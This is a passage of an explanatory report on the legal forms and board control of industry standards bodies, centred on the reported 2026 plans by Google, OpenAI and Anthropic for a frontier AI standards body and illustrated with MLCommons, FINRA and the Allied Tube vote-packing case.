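# Legal form and governance of industry bodies that set AI safety standards

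## What standards bodies do and which legal forms they can take

A standards body is an organisation that writes and maintains agreed technical or procedural requirements, such as the format of a payment message between banks or the steps a medical device maker must take to control risk. Governments run some standards bodies, but many others are private and get much of their money, staff and drafts from the companies that will have to follow the standards. A contributor is a company or person that gives a standards body money, staff, drafts or technology.

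Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, may soon have its own standards body. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). By late September the project was tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

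The three companies are rivals, and rivals that want common rules have to develop them within some legal structure. A standards body's legal form, meaning the kind of legal person it is under company, association or foundation law, affects who can appoint its board, change its rules or sell its assets. The right form depends on what the body is supposed to do.

### Four jobs under one name

Organisations called "standards bodies" do one or more of four jobs: writing standards, testing against them, certifying companies (or accrediting the auditors who do), and punishing breaches. People often treat these jobs as one, which makes arguments about independence hard to follow, because each job calls for a different degree of independence from the companies concerned.

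Standards bodies need AI developers' help to write standards. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety frameworks of five developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta) with international risk management standards, mainly those of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The company frameworks were more specific. They described what triggers an evaluation and set capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the company promises extra safeguards. The international standards had a settled vocabulary and decades of use in high-stakes industries, but they were abstract, and ISO reviews its standards only every five years. This suggests that developers hold much of the knowledge needed to write a frontier AI standard. However, the paper also found that company frameworks often didn't explain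 why a threshold was set where it was, and a developer that helps draft a common threshold has an obvious incentive to set it just above its own next model. Company engineers should therefore take part in drafting, alongside people who can require them to give reasons.

A tester needs deep access to a product and no stake in the result. How much the stake matters depends on whether outsiders can repeat the test. MLCommons, an engineering consortium that runs the MLPerf benchmarks for AI systems, lets members submit their own results and take part in reviewing them, according to its *Join Our Community*. This is close to companies marking one another's work, but it is probably good enough for performance figures, since a rival has the hardware to rerun a suspicious result and a motive to expose it. But nobody can safely publish the full details of a test of whether a model helps to build a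 biological weapon, so outsiders have to trust whoever ran it. The three companies were still considering in late September whether SAFA should assess models in-house, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already runs evaluations for the federal government.

A certifier attests that a company or product meets a standard, and an accreditor attests that the certifier or auditor is fit to do so. The company under audit normally pays the auditor and can choose a different one next time, so auditors have a reason to be lenient. Accreditation exists partly to counter this incentive, but it does little good if the companies under audit also control the accreditor. ISO writes standards and leaves certification to others. SAFA's plans are broader, covering both common standards and a system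 for qualifying independent auditors, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language account of The Information's report.

Punishing companies requires more independence from the industry than anything else a standards body does. A fine or an expulsion costs the accused company money and usually helps its competitors, so neither the company nor its rivals are credible judges. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, this rules out many of the people who know the subject best. The accused will also contest the decision, so the body needs written charges, a hearing and a way to appeal. A private body can penalise only companies that have agreed to its rules, unless the state gives it authority, as the US government does for the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which disciplines brokerage firms. The planned functions that 李 lists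 for SAFA include rules for reporting incidents and a way to put the developers' voluntary commitments into practice, but no penalties.

One organisation can do several of these jobs if different people do them and cannot overrule one another. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings technology companies together with civil society groups and universities, tries something similar on a smaller scale. According to its *Transparency and Governance*, the directors approve overall strategy but do not decide the substance of individual projects, so that companies on the board cannot dictate a recommendation. A rule like this is weak if it is easy to repeal, and who controls the repeal procedure depends in good part on the organisation's legal form.

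### What a legal person is for

A legal person is an entity other than a human being that can own property, sign contracts, employ people, and sue or be sued in its own name. A group can draft a standard without being one, but it needs a legal person to rent an office or hire staff. If it has none of its own, one of the participating companies has to be the tenant and employer. Partnership on AI, for example, employed 28 people in 2024 and paid $637,513 for office rent, utilities and cleaning, according to its *2024 990 form* (2026), the annual return that US tax-exempt organisations file.

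Copyright in a jointly written standard initially belongs to its many authors or their employers, and if each keeps its share, any of them may be able to obstruct a revision. A legal person can hold all the rights, or at least a licence to them. MLCommons, for example, directs people who join a working group to a contributor licence agreement, according to its *Get Involved* page.

Whoever owns the trademarks on a standards body's name and compliance mark can stop a company from putting the mark on a model that fails the standard. For a body without state backing, this may be the strongest sanction available. The owner can also sell the mark or license it to companies it favors.

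When a standards body is incorporated, legal claims over a carelessly written standard or a leak of confidential information about a model fall first on the body and its assets. Participants normally risk only what they have paid in, though they remain liable for their own wrongdoing.

### The available forms

An unincorporated consortium is a group of companies that work together under a contract, or just by habit, without forming a separate legal entity. It costs almost nothing to start, so it suits new efforts that may not last. But one participant has to hold the trademark, bank account and servers for the others, and courts in some countries may treat the participants as partners who are liable for one another's debts. Groups that survive tend to incorporate. MLPerf began in 2018 as a consortium, possibly an unincorporated one, and its founder, the Google engineer Peter Mattson, later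 founded MLCommons, according to MLCommons' *Leadership*.

A membership association is a non-profit whose members hold votes but own no shares. The members typically elect the board, and they cannot sell their membership for a profit or draw a dividend. A non-profit may earn a surplus. MLCommons, for example, took in $1.2 million more than it spent in 2023, according to the tax data in ProPublica's *Mlcommons Association*. But nobody may keep the surplus for themselves. The bylaws of Mplify, a telecommunications industry association, state in typical wording that none of its net earnings or assets may go to the benefit of a member, a director or any other private person.

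A company that takes part in a standards association is not always a member in the legal sense, and may have none of the rights that the law gives to members. At the Connectivity Standards Alliance, which writes standards for smart-home devices, only "Promoter Members" are members under California's non-profit law. The Alliance's *Corporate Bylaws* (2021) class the companies known as Participants, Adopters and Associates as non-members.

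A foundation, in the strict sense, is a legal person with a purpose and a board but no members or owners. Swiss and Dutch law provide for it directly. In the United States the nearest equivalent is a non-profit corporation without voting members, whose board fills its own vacancies. Partnership on AI appears to work this way. The tax return requires a filer to state whether members or other people can elect directors and, if so, to explain how. Partnership on AI explained several other points of governance but not this one, so it probably answered no. Its more than 100 "Partners" apply for membership and take part in the work, but do not seem to choose the board. A rule on the board's composition restrains it. According to Partnership on AI, the bylaws require equal numbers of directors from for-profit companies and from not-for-profit organisations, but its *Updated bylaws expand size and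 grow diversity of voices on Board* promises a "balance" between them. At the end of 2024 the board had 19 voting directors, who cannot be divided equally, so either one of them belongs to neither group or the looser wording now applies.

Many bodies call themselves foundations without having that legal form, so the name does not show who holds the votes. The OpenInfra Foundation, which supports open-source software for data centres, set itself up as a Delaware trade association with three classes of members. OWASP (2025), a software security group, is a Delaware corporation whose full name is "The OWASP Foundation, Inc". The PyTorch Foundation, which supports a widely used set of AI programming tools, runs inside the Linux Foundation. Under the terms that companies sign when they join, its governing board needs the Linux Foundation's approval.

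A share-based company has owners who hold transferable shares or similar interests. In an ordinary corporation, the shareholders elect the directors, usually with one vote per share, and receive the profits and the proceeds of a sale. A limited liability company (LLC) has fewer fixed rules. Its owners, whom the law also calls members, write an operating agreement that can divide votes and profits in almost any way they like. A public benefit corporation has ordinary shares, but its charter also names a public benefit. Delaware law requires its directors to balance that benefit against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of other people the company affects. The shareholders still elect those directors. The company form appeals to standards bodies because a company can raise investment and decide quickly, but its shares can also be bought.

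A cooperative belongs to the people or firms that use its services. Traditionally, each member has one vote regardless of the size of its stake, and any surplus goes back to members in proportion to their use, but practice varies. For example, Swift, the Belgian cooperative that runs the messaging network between banks, allots shares according to how much each bank uses the network. A cooperative of AI developers would look much like a membership association, but its members would own it and might be able to take money out.

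The last form is the hosted project, a standards effort inside an existing non-profit that supplies its legal and financial structure. The Linux Foundation, which houses many open-source projects, calls this arrangement a "directed fund". In one such fund, the Confidential Computing Consortium (2025), companies must belong to the Linux Foundation before they can join, and the governing board can amend the charter only with the host's approval. Within these limits, a project can decide how its members are represented. At LF Edge (2021), another directed fund, each premier member appoints a representative to the governing board, while the general members together elect one a year. Some of the Linux Foundation's hosting agreements also mention a series limited liability company, an LLC with compartments that can keep their assets and debts separate, so a hosted project may have some legal structure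 of its own. The Linux Foundation itself comes under Oregon's non-profit corporation law, and its paying members have only limited voting rights.

### Legal form and tax status are separate choices

A corporation that is non-profit under state law is not automatically exempt from income tax, because the law that creates a body does not determine how a tax authority treats it. The two US exemptions that matter most for standards bodies are section 501(c)(3) of the Internal Revenue Code, which covers charitable, scientific and similar organisations, and section 501(c)(6), which covers business leagues that promote the common interests of an industry.

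Delaware best shows that legal form and tax status are separate, because its non-stock corporation (a corporation without shares) can serve almost any non-profit purpose. The OpenInfra Foundation took this form and tied its purposes to section 501(c)(6). The Automotive Edge Computing Consortium (AECC), which works on data networks for connected cars, has the same form, but its bylaws give the board "sole discretion" over whether to seek a federal tax exemption (AECC, 2025). Another Delaware non-stock corporation, with charitable or scientific purposes, could qualify under section 501(c)(3). Describing SAFA as "a Delaware non-profit" would therefore leave its tax status unspecified.

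Tax status affects how a standards body raises money. Partnership on AI and MLCommons are AI non-profits that each had revenue of $7 million to $10 million in 2024. Donors can deduct gifts to Partnership on AI from their taxable income, according to ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*, but not gifts to MLCommons, which is a business league. Partnership on AI reported about $8.4 million in contributions, some 93% of its revenue. MLCommons reported no contributions and recorded nearly all its revenue as income from its programmes. Partnership on AI treats its main corporate funding as gifts that the companies cannot earmark, to keep them from steering particular programmes.

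### Six existing bodies

Three of the bodies in the table below deal specifically with AI: Partnership on AI, MLCommons and the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum is an industry non-profit dating from 2023, with a board of member-company representatives, as its *Our mission* sets out. The other three are older general standards organisations, usually described as follows. ISO is an association under the Swiss Civil Code whose members are national standards institutes, one per country, so companies take part through their national institute. ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, is a French non-profit association that companies can join directly. The IEEE Standards Association, which develops the Wi-Fi standards, is a unit of the engineers' society IEEE and has no separate legal personality.

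| Body | Legal form | Tax status | Who chooses the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Non-profit with member companies | 501(c)(6) | Member companies supply its representatives |
| Partnership on AI | Non-profit corporation, apparently without voting members | 501(c)(3) | Apparently the board itself, within a rule on balance |
| MLCommons | Membership association | 501(c)(6) | Voting members |
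| ISO | Swiss association | Swiss law decides | National standards institutes |
| IEEE Standards Association | Unit of IEEE, a New York non-profit corporation | 501(c)(3), through IEEE | Its members elect some governors |
| ETSI | French association | French law decides | Members, in a general assembly |

None of the six has shareholders, but entries that look alike can still hide large differences, as with MLCommons. A company with 500 or more employees pays $90,000 a year, plus a one-time joining fee of the same amount, and gets a vote. According to MLCommons's list of membership levels, a non-profit or government agency of the same size pays the same and gets the same access but no vote, while university faculty can join free and vote. The members elect the board, but a public agency can pay the full fee and contribute to the benchmarks without having any part in the election. The closest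 it could come to buying a vote is a sponsorship for automotive benchmarking only, which carries limited voting rights and is open to any organisation for $18,000 a year, plus a one-time joining fee of the same amount.

Anyone who names a body's legal form therefore also has to specify who controls the body, what tax it pays, how someone could take it over, and who will believe that it is independent.

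## The 2026 plans for a shared frontier AI standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic spent the summer of 2026 asking the US government to help supervise frontier AI, though they disagreed about how much power the government should have. By late September they were planning SAFA, a body with no government supervisor. Much of what is public about this change comes from reporters' anonymous sources. The proposals the companies published themselves describe bodies quite different from SAFA.

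### The June frameworks

The White House issued an executive order on advanced AI on 1 June, and all three companies published more ambitious proposals that month. OpenAI published its proposal a day after the order, the same week its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders (Khan 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) gives the main role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal evaluator inside the Commerce Department. Congress would make CAISI permanent and, once the center had enough staff and computing power, require a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes to a model but not block its release, and if CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty. CAISI would also certify private assessors.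 OpenAI wrote that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules.

Anthropic (2026) proposed a stronger regulator. Frontier developers would check their models for specified catastrophic risks, publish the results and be accountable to a government agency that could act on them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on the same theme on 10 June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Qualified third parties would test for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* explains that the agency could block a model or pull it from the market, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft.

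Google's plan was the closest of the three to a private standards body. *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) suggested a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, which the industry would fund and a federal agency would oversee. Google named the Commerce, Treasury and Energy departments as possible overseers. A private body could pay market salaries, which Google thought would help it hire AI experts, and its staff could hold security clearances. The board would include independent directors and industry representatives, but Google did not specify how many of each.

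A company would become a FARO member by developing a frontier model. Google suggested treating any model trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (the individual calculations used in training) as a frontier model until the FARO or a federal institute could write a test based on what models can do. Anthropic's threshold was 10²⁵ operations. According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments*, Anthropic's rules would apply only to developers that also had more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending.

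The FARO's first task would be to oversee annual "procedural" audits, in which an outside firm checks whether a developer followed its own published safety framework. These audits can't show whether the framework is any good, and Google planned to move to audits against common standards once those existed. Companies could respond to the findings before the auditor finalised its report. The report would go to the FARO in confidence, so outsiders would depend on the FARO to notice a weak audit.

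Google didn't say which legal form a FARO should take. It cited as precedents FINRA, the New York Stock Exchange, the regulator of company auditors, the body that sets reliability rules for the electricity grid, state bar associations and the American Medical Association, and described them all as private, industry-funded bodies that bind their members under a government agency's veto. Their legal forms differ too much to settle the question. The New York Stock Exchange belongs to a listed company with shareholders, while Congress created the auditors' regulator as a non-profit corporation. The American Medical Association hardly fits Google's description, since doctors don't have to join it and state boards license them.

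### Hassabis's essay and the Treasury proposal

While the companies were publishing these frameworks, the government was handling model releases ad hoc. In June an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure to follow. OpenAI then agreed to limit its GPT-5.6 model to government-vetted partners at launch. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, called the action against Anthropic "a bit of a wake-up call" in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*.

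On 14 July he published his own plan. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, called for a federally overseen standards body on the model of FINRA, with most of its money coming from industry. It would work as follows:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and updates them regularly. A model that passes certain thresholds counts as "Frontier-class", wherever it comes from and whether or not its developer publishes it openly. Models below the thresholds, such as those of most startups and universities, are exempt.
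2. The developer voluntarily shares the model with the body up to 30 days before release.
3. The body assesses the model for dangers such as cyberattack skills, help with biological threats and signs of deception. Federal agencies and the US National Laboratories join in where national security is at stake.
4. Once the tests have proved reliable, passing them becomes a condition for release in the US market.

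Frontier developers would help write the tests at first. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough. In the voluntary phase, developers would hand over models up to 30 days before release, so a developer could hand one over the day before and still comply.

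In his essay, Hassabis wrote that the board "includes" independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI, but not that they would form a majority. Reports of the plan often describe the board as majority-independent, a detail from his interview with Axios, in which he also pictured seats for industry and government. Without a majority, independent directors can object to a lenient standard but cannot stop it. Hassabis did not specify in either the essay or the interview who would appoint them.

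Altman and Elon Musk each called the plan "thoughtful", and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who usually opposes technology regulation, preferred it to direct government control, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis' FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026). But Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* found that Amodei still wanted a federal agency able to block releases from its first day, while Altman was promoting a US-led international forum that would certify countries as well as companies. Critics feared that any complex certification system would entrench the three largest developers, which already have the lawyers and security teams to get through it.

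Within a week Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Trump administration was considering something similar. The sources said Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that supervises US securities markets and FINRA. They said the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing the proposal and President Trump had not yet seen it. They also said it was meant to satisfy both Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks and AI companies tired of unpredictable intervention, according to Claims Journal's reprint of the story, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

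The proposal left the new body's legal form unclear. Bloomberg's reporters called it an "agency" but compared it to FINRA, which is not part of the government, so it could have been a public authority or a private corporation. They could not establish who would fund it or what the SEC would do. The SEC was an odd choice of supervisor, because its expertise is in securities and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares.

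### From a draft order to SAFA

The White House met the leading AI companies on 4 August to clear up confusion about how it would regulate frontier models, but smaller labs were unhappy that the rules remained private (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*).

At some point officials drafted an executive order to create a public-private regulator but never issued it. It isn't clear whether this was Bessent's proposal or a separate one. Anonymous sources give two accounts of why it stalled. 李 attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the draft did not win enough support inside the administration. Both may be true, since objections from two of the industry's most powerful executives would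 have made it easier for officials who already had doubts to reject the draft.

According to 李, the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government became further involved. If so, the companies may see SAFA as a first stage before federal supervision. Its founding documents would then need to allow for a supervisor that does not yet exist, but also work without one in case federal supervision never happens.

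OpenAI's on-the-record statement in mid-September covered only the joint work and its origin in Hassabis's proposal, The Straits Times reported. The tentative name, timetable, planned functions and absence of government oversight all come from unnamed sources who spoke to The Information. Stan wrote in The Next Web that the site had not independently verified the story.

Two days before OpenAI's statement, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere opposed the plan, accusing the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to those labs writing them.

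### What SAFA would do and what remained undecided

SAFA's reported functions are narrower than those of the body Hassabis described. Besides its work on incident reporting, voluntary commitments and auditors, it would set standards for the tests that third parties run on a model before release, and define which models need assessment. Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round, but SAFA's standards, written by three of their competitors, could apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

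The dispute over whether SAFA should also run tests was partly about CAISI. Some members of the working group thought CAISI lacked the resources for increasingly complex evaluations and wanted SAFA to add more, according to 李, but the group had not settled how the two would divide the work. If SAFA only wrote standards, it could manage with a modest staff. Testing frontier models would require a great deal of computing power, secure facilities and access to its founders' most valuable secrets, and would make SAFA much more expensive to run.

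| Plan | Kind of body | Government's role | Power over a model's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June | Federal evaluator (CAISI) | Runs the body | Can recommend changes |
| Anthropic, June | Federal agency, with third-party testers | Runs the agency | Can block or withdraw a model |
| Google's FARO, June | Private, with industry funding | An agency oversees it and can veto its decisions | Checks safety practices before release |
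| Hassabis, July | Public-private partnership or self-regulatory organisation | Federal oversight | None at first, later a compulsory test |
| Treasury, July (unnamed sources) | Regulator similar to FINRA | The SEC oversees it | Unclear |
| SAFA, September (unnamed sources) | Private standards body | None | Unclear |

The candidates the working group had discussed for chief executive, chair and other posts included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluation non-profit METR, and Paul Christiano, an adviser to CAISI who also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The group had not yet approached some of these people.

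Well-known names might make SAFA look independent, but they say little about who would control it. As of late September the following points were open or unreported:

- The companies had not disclosed a legal form. FINRA, their reported model, is a non-profit corporation with member firms, but SAFA could copy FINRA's functions in almost any of the available forms.
- The working group had not fixed the membership rules, so it was unclear whether a company subject to SAFA's standards would get a vote on them.
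- Nobody had reported how many board seats the founders would hold, or who could remove a chair who displeased them.
- Hassabis expected industry to pay most of the cost of his version, but there was no budget or formula for SAFA.
- Stan found no description of its enforcement powers. FINRA's come from federal law and SEC oversight, and SAFA as planned would have neither.

A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, which the same three companies founded with Microsoft, doubted that another organisation would help. According to 李, this person told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create new institutions in response to public worry. The objection is fair, because the Forum also works on frontier safety and industry standards. SAFA would need powers that the Forum lacks, and its founders had not yet settled what those would be.

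By early December 2026 there was no public confirmation that the three companies had incorporated or launched SAFA, though the reported launch window was still open. They may have incorporated it without announcing it, since a Delaware corporation comes into existence when its founders file a certificate with the state.

### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The industry gained a second forum for standards five days after the SAFA report. On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to set up internal controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the auditors' reports. According to the National Law Review, the companies also agreed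 to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices.

The Accord has no legal force, sets no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance, though Trump called it "morally binding". It also cannot exempt meetings between competitors from antitrust law. But it does bring Meta and Nvidia, whose chief executives had reportedly helped to stall the draft order, into talks on common standards. The six signatories could hold those talks within SAFA or develop a competing set of standards outside it.

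The Accord also does not define an independent auditor, set qualifications for one or require anyone to publish audit results, a gap SAFA was supposed to fill. At a meeting with administration officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, a Reuters report in The Standard based on a White House statement. They would also "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by 31 January. Unless SAFA starts qualifying auditors before the end of the year, each company will choose its first auditor by its own criteria.

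OpenAI and Anthropic made a similar promise abroad in November, when they joined eight other AI companies, including Cohere, and six governments in signing the "Paris call for AI safety and security". Its signatories agree to develop and follow common technical standards. Google, Meta and the US government had not signed when BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* appeared, so the three companies behind SAFA have not all made this commitment yet.

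Federal supervision could still return. On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that coordinates the administration's AI strategy, and gave it 120 days to recommend how to oversee the technology. Its report is therefore due around 1 February 2027. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force. He chaired the SEC, which oversees FINRA, from 2017 to 2020, so he knows the FINRA model as a supervisor. Clayton has made incident reporting a central priority, and the task force is considering making it mandatory, according to MeriTalk. If the government adopts its own reporting rule, SAFA will have to fit its reporting standard to that rule, possibly within weeks of SAFA's launch.

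## How members control an association

If SAFA becomes a membership association, its members will be able to control its standards both by voting on the final text and by influencing who joins, who writes the draft, who hears appeals and who can change the rules.

### From draft to adopted standard

Suppose an association of AI developers wants a standard for testing a model's cyberattack capabilities before release, and one member wants a lenient threshold.

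Members can influence a standard before drafting begins if they control admissions, because they can decide which rivals, customers and critics take part. An admission rule that requires a frontier model, for example, excludes every auditor and university. Once admitted, a member's rights depend on its membership class. At MLCommons, as described above, a public agency can pay the full fee and still have no vote.

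A committee drafts the standard. Its engineers choose the test tasks and propose the threshold, and most other members of the association will never study the details, so a committee seat often gives a member more influence than a vote at the general meeting. The chair sets the agenda and decides who speaks. If the committee works by consensus, the chair may also judge when members have agreed, and can therefore override a lone objector or prolong the discussion until opponents give up.

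Members then vote on the draft standard. The result can depend on who votes, how large a majority the rules require and whether abstentions count. In many associations the board must also approve the text before publication. A member who opposes the standard may only need allies on the board to delay it, since an unpublished standard binds nobody. Those who lose can appeal, but if the board hears the appeal, it is reviewing its own decision to approve the standard.

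Whoever can amend the bylaws can change all these rules, which is why amendments often require more than a simple majority.

A strict standard has to pass every stage, so a member that wants no standard may need to win at only one to block it. Members therefore often control an association by preventing it from acting.

### Chairs and drafting committees

Committee chairs usually work for a company with a stake in the result. Baron and Kanevskaia's *Competition for SDO Leadership Positions* describes people in such posts as having "dual allegiance", to the standards body and to their employer. American officials have worried for years about how many chairs Chinese companies hold. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, considers that count the wrong way to measure influence. Its *America's National Security Concerns Over China Shouldn't Imperil Its Leadership*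 (2023) accepts that a chair can shape the agenda, the speaking order and the conduct of meetings, but argues from how committees work, rather than from measurements, that holding the post does not amount to power.

Most of the measurements concern participation in general. *Who shapes Web standards?* (2025) counted the people organisations send to the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes the technical standards for web pages. Half of all representatives in W3C's chartered groups came from 20 of the 397 organisations. Apart from W3C's own invited experts, the four largest contingents came from major browser makers. The study mentions chairing and editing as further sources of influence but does not measure them.

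Sending more people seems to help a firm influence a standard, though the evidence is mixed. Fiedler, Larrain and Prufer (2023) reviewed earlier research on how standards bodies choose technologies. In one study, a firm's involvement in the process was a better predictor of whether it would declare a patent essential to the standard than the patent's technical merit. Another found a bias towards technologies backed by large firms that contributed heavily, but this may be because large firms have better technology. A study of four standards bodies found that the patents in their standards had received more citations than average from other inventors before the owners disclosed them.

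The closest thing to a test of committee control comes from a dispute at IEEE over its patent rules. A small drafting committee published a document for comment and then decided which suggested changes to accept. According to *Testing for Bias to Suppress Royalties for Standard-Essential Patents*, the committee was significantly less likely to adopt suggestions from firms that had opposed the new rules. The analysis comes from a consultancy, and the opponents may have suggested changes that no committee carrying out the new policy could accept. Still, the result is consistent with the idea that drafters influence the final text.

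None of this evidence isolates the effect of holding the chair, because the companies that send the most engineers probably also win many of the chairs. A developer with six engineers on a drafting committee probably has more influence than one that holds the chair but has nobody else in the room, so a rule that only rotates the chair would do little to limit large members' influence.

### Votes and vetoes on the board

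If an association has eight directors, three from the founding companies and five independents, an ordinary motion needs a majority of five votes. The founders' directors cannot pass a motion alone, but the independents can approve a standard or dismiss the chief executive without them if all five attend and agree.

Amending the bylaws requires two-thirds of the eight votes, which rounds up to six. The five independents therefore need at least one founder's vote to pass an amendment. If all three founders vote together, they can block any change to the bylaws, including one that would abolish their own seats.

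If the rule requires only two-thirds of the directors present, the five independents can amend the bylaws alone when one founder misses the meeting, since five is more than two-thirds of seven. A ninth seat for another independent would also end the founders' veto, because the six independents would then hold exactly two-thirds of the seats. But adding a seat normally takes a bylaw amendment, which the founders can block.

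If the founders elect the five independent directors, they can influence that majority of the board. They can replace an independent whose votes they dislike at the next election, or sooner if the bylaws let them remove directors during a term. An independent who wants to stay therefore has a reason to vote with the founders. If all five do so, the founders in effect have all eight votes, and the two-thirds rule no longer protects anyone from them.

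It may not protect the founders from one another either. If they elect the independents by majority vote, two of the three founders can choose all five. With their own seats, the two would then have up to seven votes, one more than they need to rewrite the bylaws over the third founder's objection.

A single long term without re-election would remove the threat of losing the seat, but the founders would still choose who fills it. Having someone other than the founders choose is a better safeguard.

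### How steel companies packed a meeting

The best-known capture of a standards vote took place at the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private US body whose National Electrical Code many states and cities adopt as law. In 1980 the code allowed builders to run electrical wires through steel tubing, called conduit, but not through flexible plastic conduit. Carlon, which made plastic conduit, proposed allowing it. Allied Tube & Conduit, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, stood to lose sales.

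To guard against domination, NFPA already barred any single interest from holding more than a third of the seats on the expert panels that reviewed proposals, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's decision in *Indian Head, Inc. v. Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation* (1987). The panel responsible for conduit first rejected Carlon's proposal, then approved it in December 1979 after more fact-finding and field demonstrations. But the proposal still had to pass the annual meeting the following May, where a simple majority of those present could send it back and there was no limit on how many votes one interest could have.

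The steel companies began organising in January. Allied spent more than $100,000 to have 155 people, including employees, sales agents and the wife of its national sales director, join NFPA and register for and attend its meeting. Other steel interests recruited more people, bringing the total to 230. At the meeting, Allied's people followed a seating chart, and group leaders told them how to vote and kept in touch by walkie-talkie and hand signals. Few had the technical documents they needed to follow the debate, and none spoke against the proposal.

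The motion to return the proposal to the panel passed by 394 votes to 390. If four recruits had stayed at home, the vote would have tied and the motion would have failed. The steel group made up less than 1% of NFPA's more than 31,500 members but, if all of them voted, cast 29% of the votes. Allied had paid roughly $650 for each of its voters.

Members could vote only if they had belonged to NFPA for at least 30 days. This waiting period mainly hurt Carlon, although such rules should make packing harder. The man in charge of Carlon's campaign did not realise until about 18 April that members could return a proposal to the panel by a motion from the floor, and by then it was too late to sign up more voters. Carlon appealed to NFPA's board of directors, which found that Allied had circumvented the rules without violating them and let the vote stand.

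Carlon sued under antitrust law. A jury found that Allied had subverted NFPA's process and unreasonably restrained trade, and it put Carlon's lost profits at $3.8 million, which the law triples. The trial judge threw out the verdict. US antitrust law does not punish companies for jointly lobbying the government, even for laws that hurt competitors, and he thought this protection also covered attempts to influence a code that governments routinely adopt. The appeals court reinstated the jury's award.

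In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the appeals court's ruling by seven votes to two. It held that NFPA was a private association whose members included competitors with a financial incentive to restrain trade, and that legislatures' adopting its code did not make it a kind of legislature. Allied had an economic interest in the standard and had taken part in deciding it, so it had no immunity for the harm the standard caused in the market independently of any law that adopted it. Strict compliance with NFPA's rules was not enough to protect Allied, because an association cannot excuse its members' anticompetitive conduct by adopting rules with inadequate safeguards.

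Allied had better arguments than this outcome suggests. In the transcript of the U.S. Supreme Court hearing in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), one justice remarked that people would call the same tactic clever politics in Congress or the Iowa caucuses. Carlon's lawyer conceded that no specific rule forbade diluting other members' votes. He also thought it would probably have been acceptable for Allied to call up steel-industry people who already belonged to NFPA.

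Plastic conduit also raised a real safety question, because it can give off toxic fumes when it burns. When NFPA added the product to its 1984 code, it allowed it only in low buildings. The packed vote may have produced a defensible result by illegitimate means. AI developers could easily end up in the same position, because a company can sincerely believe a rival's model is dangerous and also profit from keeping it off the market.

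The lawsuit did not get plastic conduit into the 1981 edition. By the time the Supreme Court ruled, eight years after the vote, NFPA had changed its rules to prevent a repeat, which probably helped later applicants more than the damages did.

### The price of a majority

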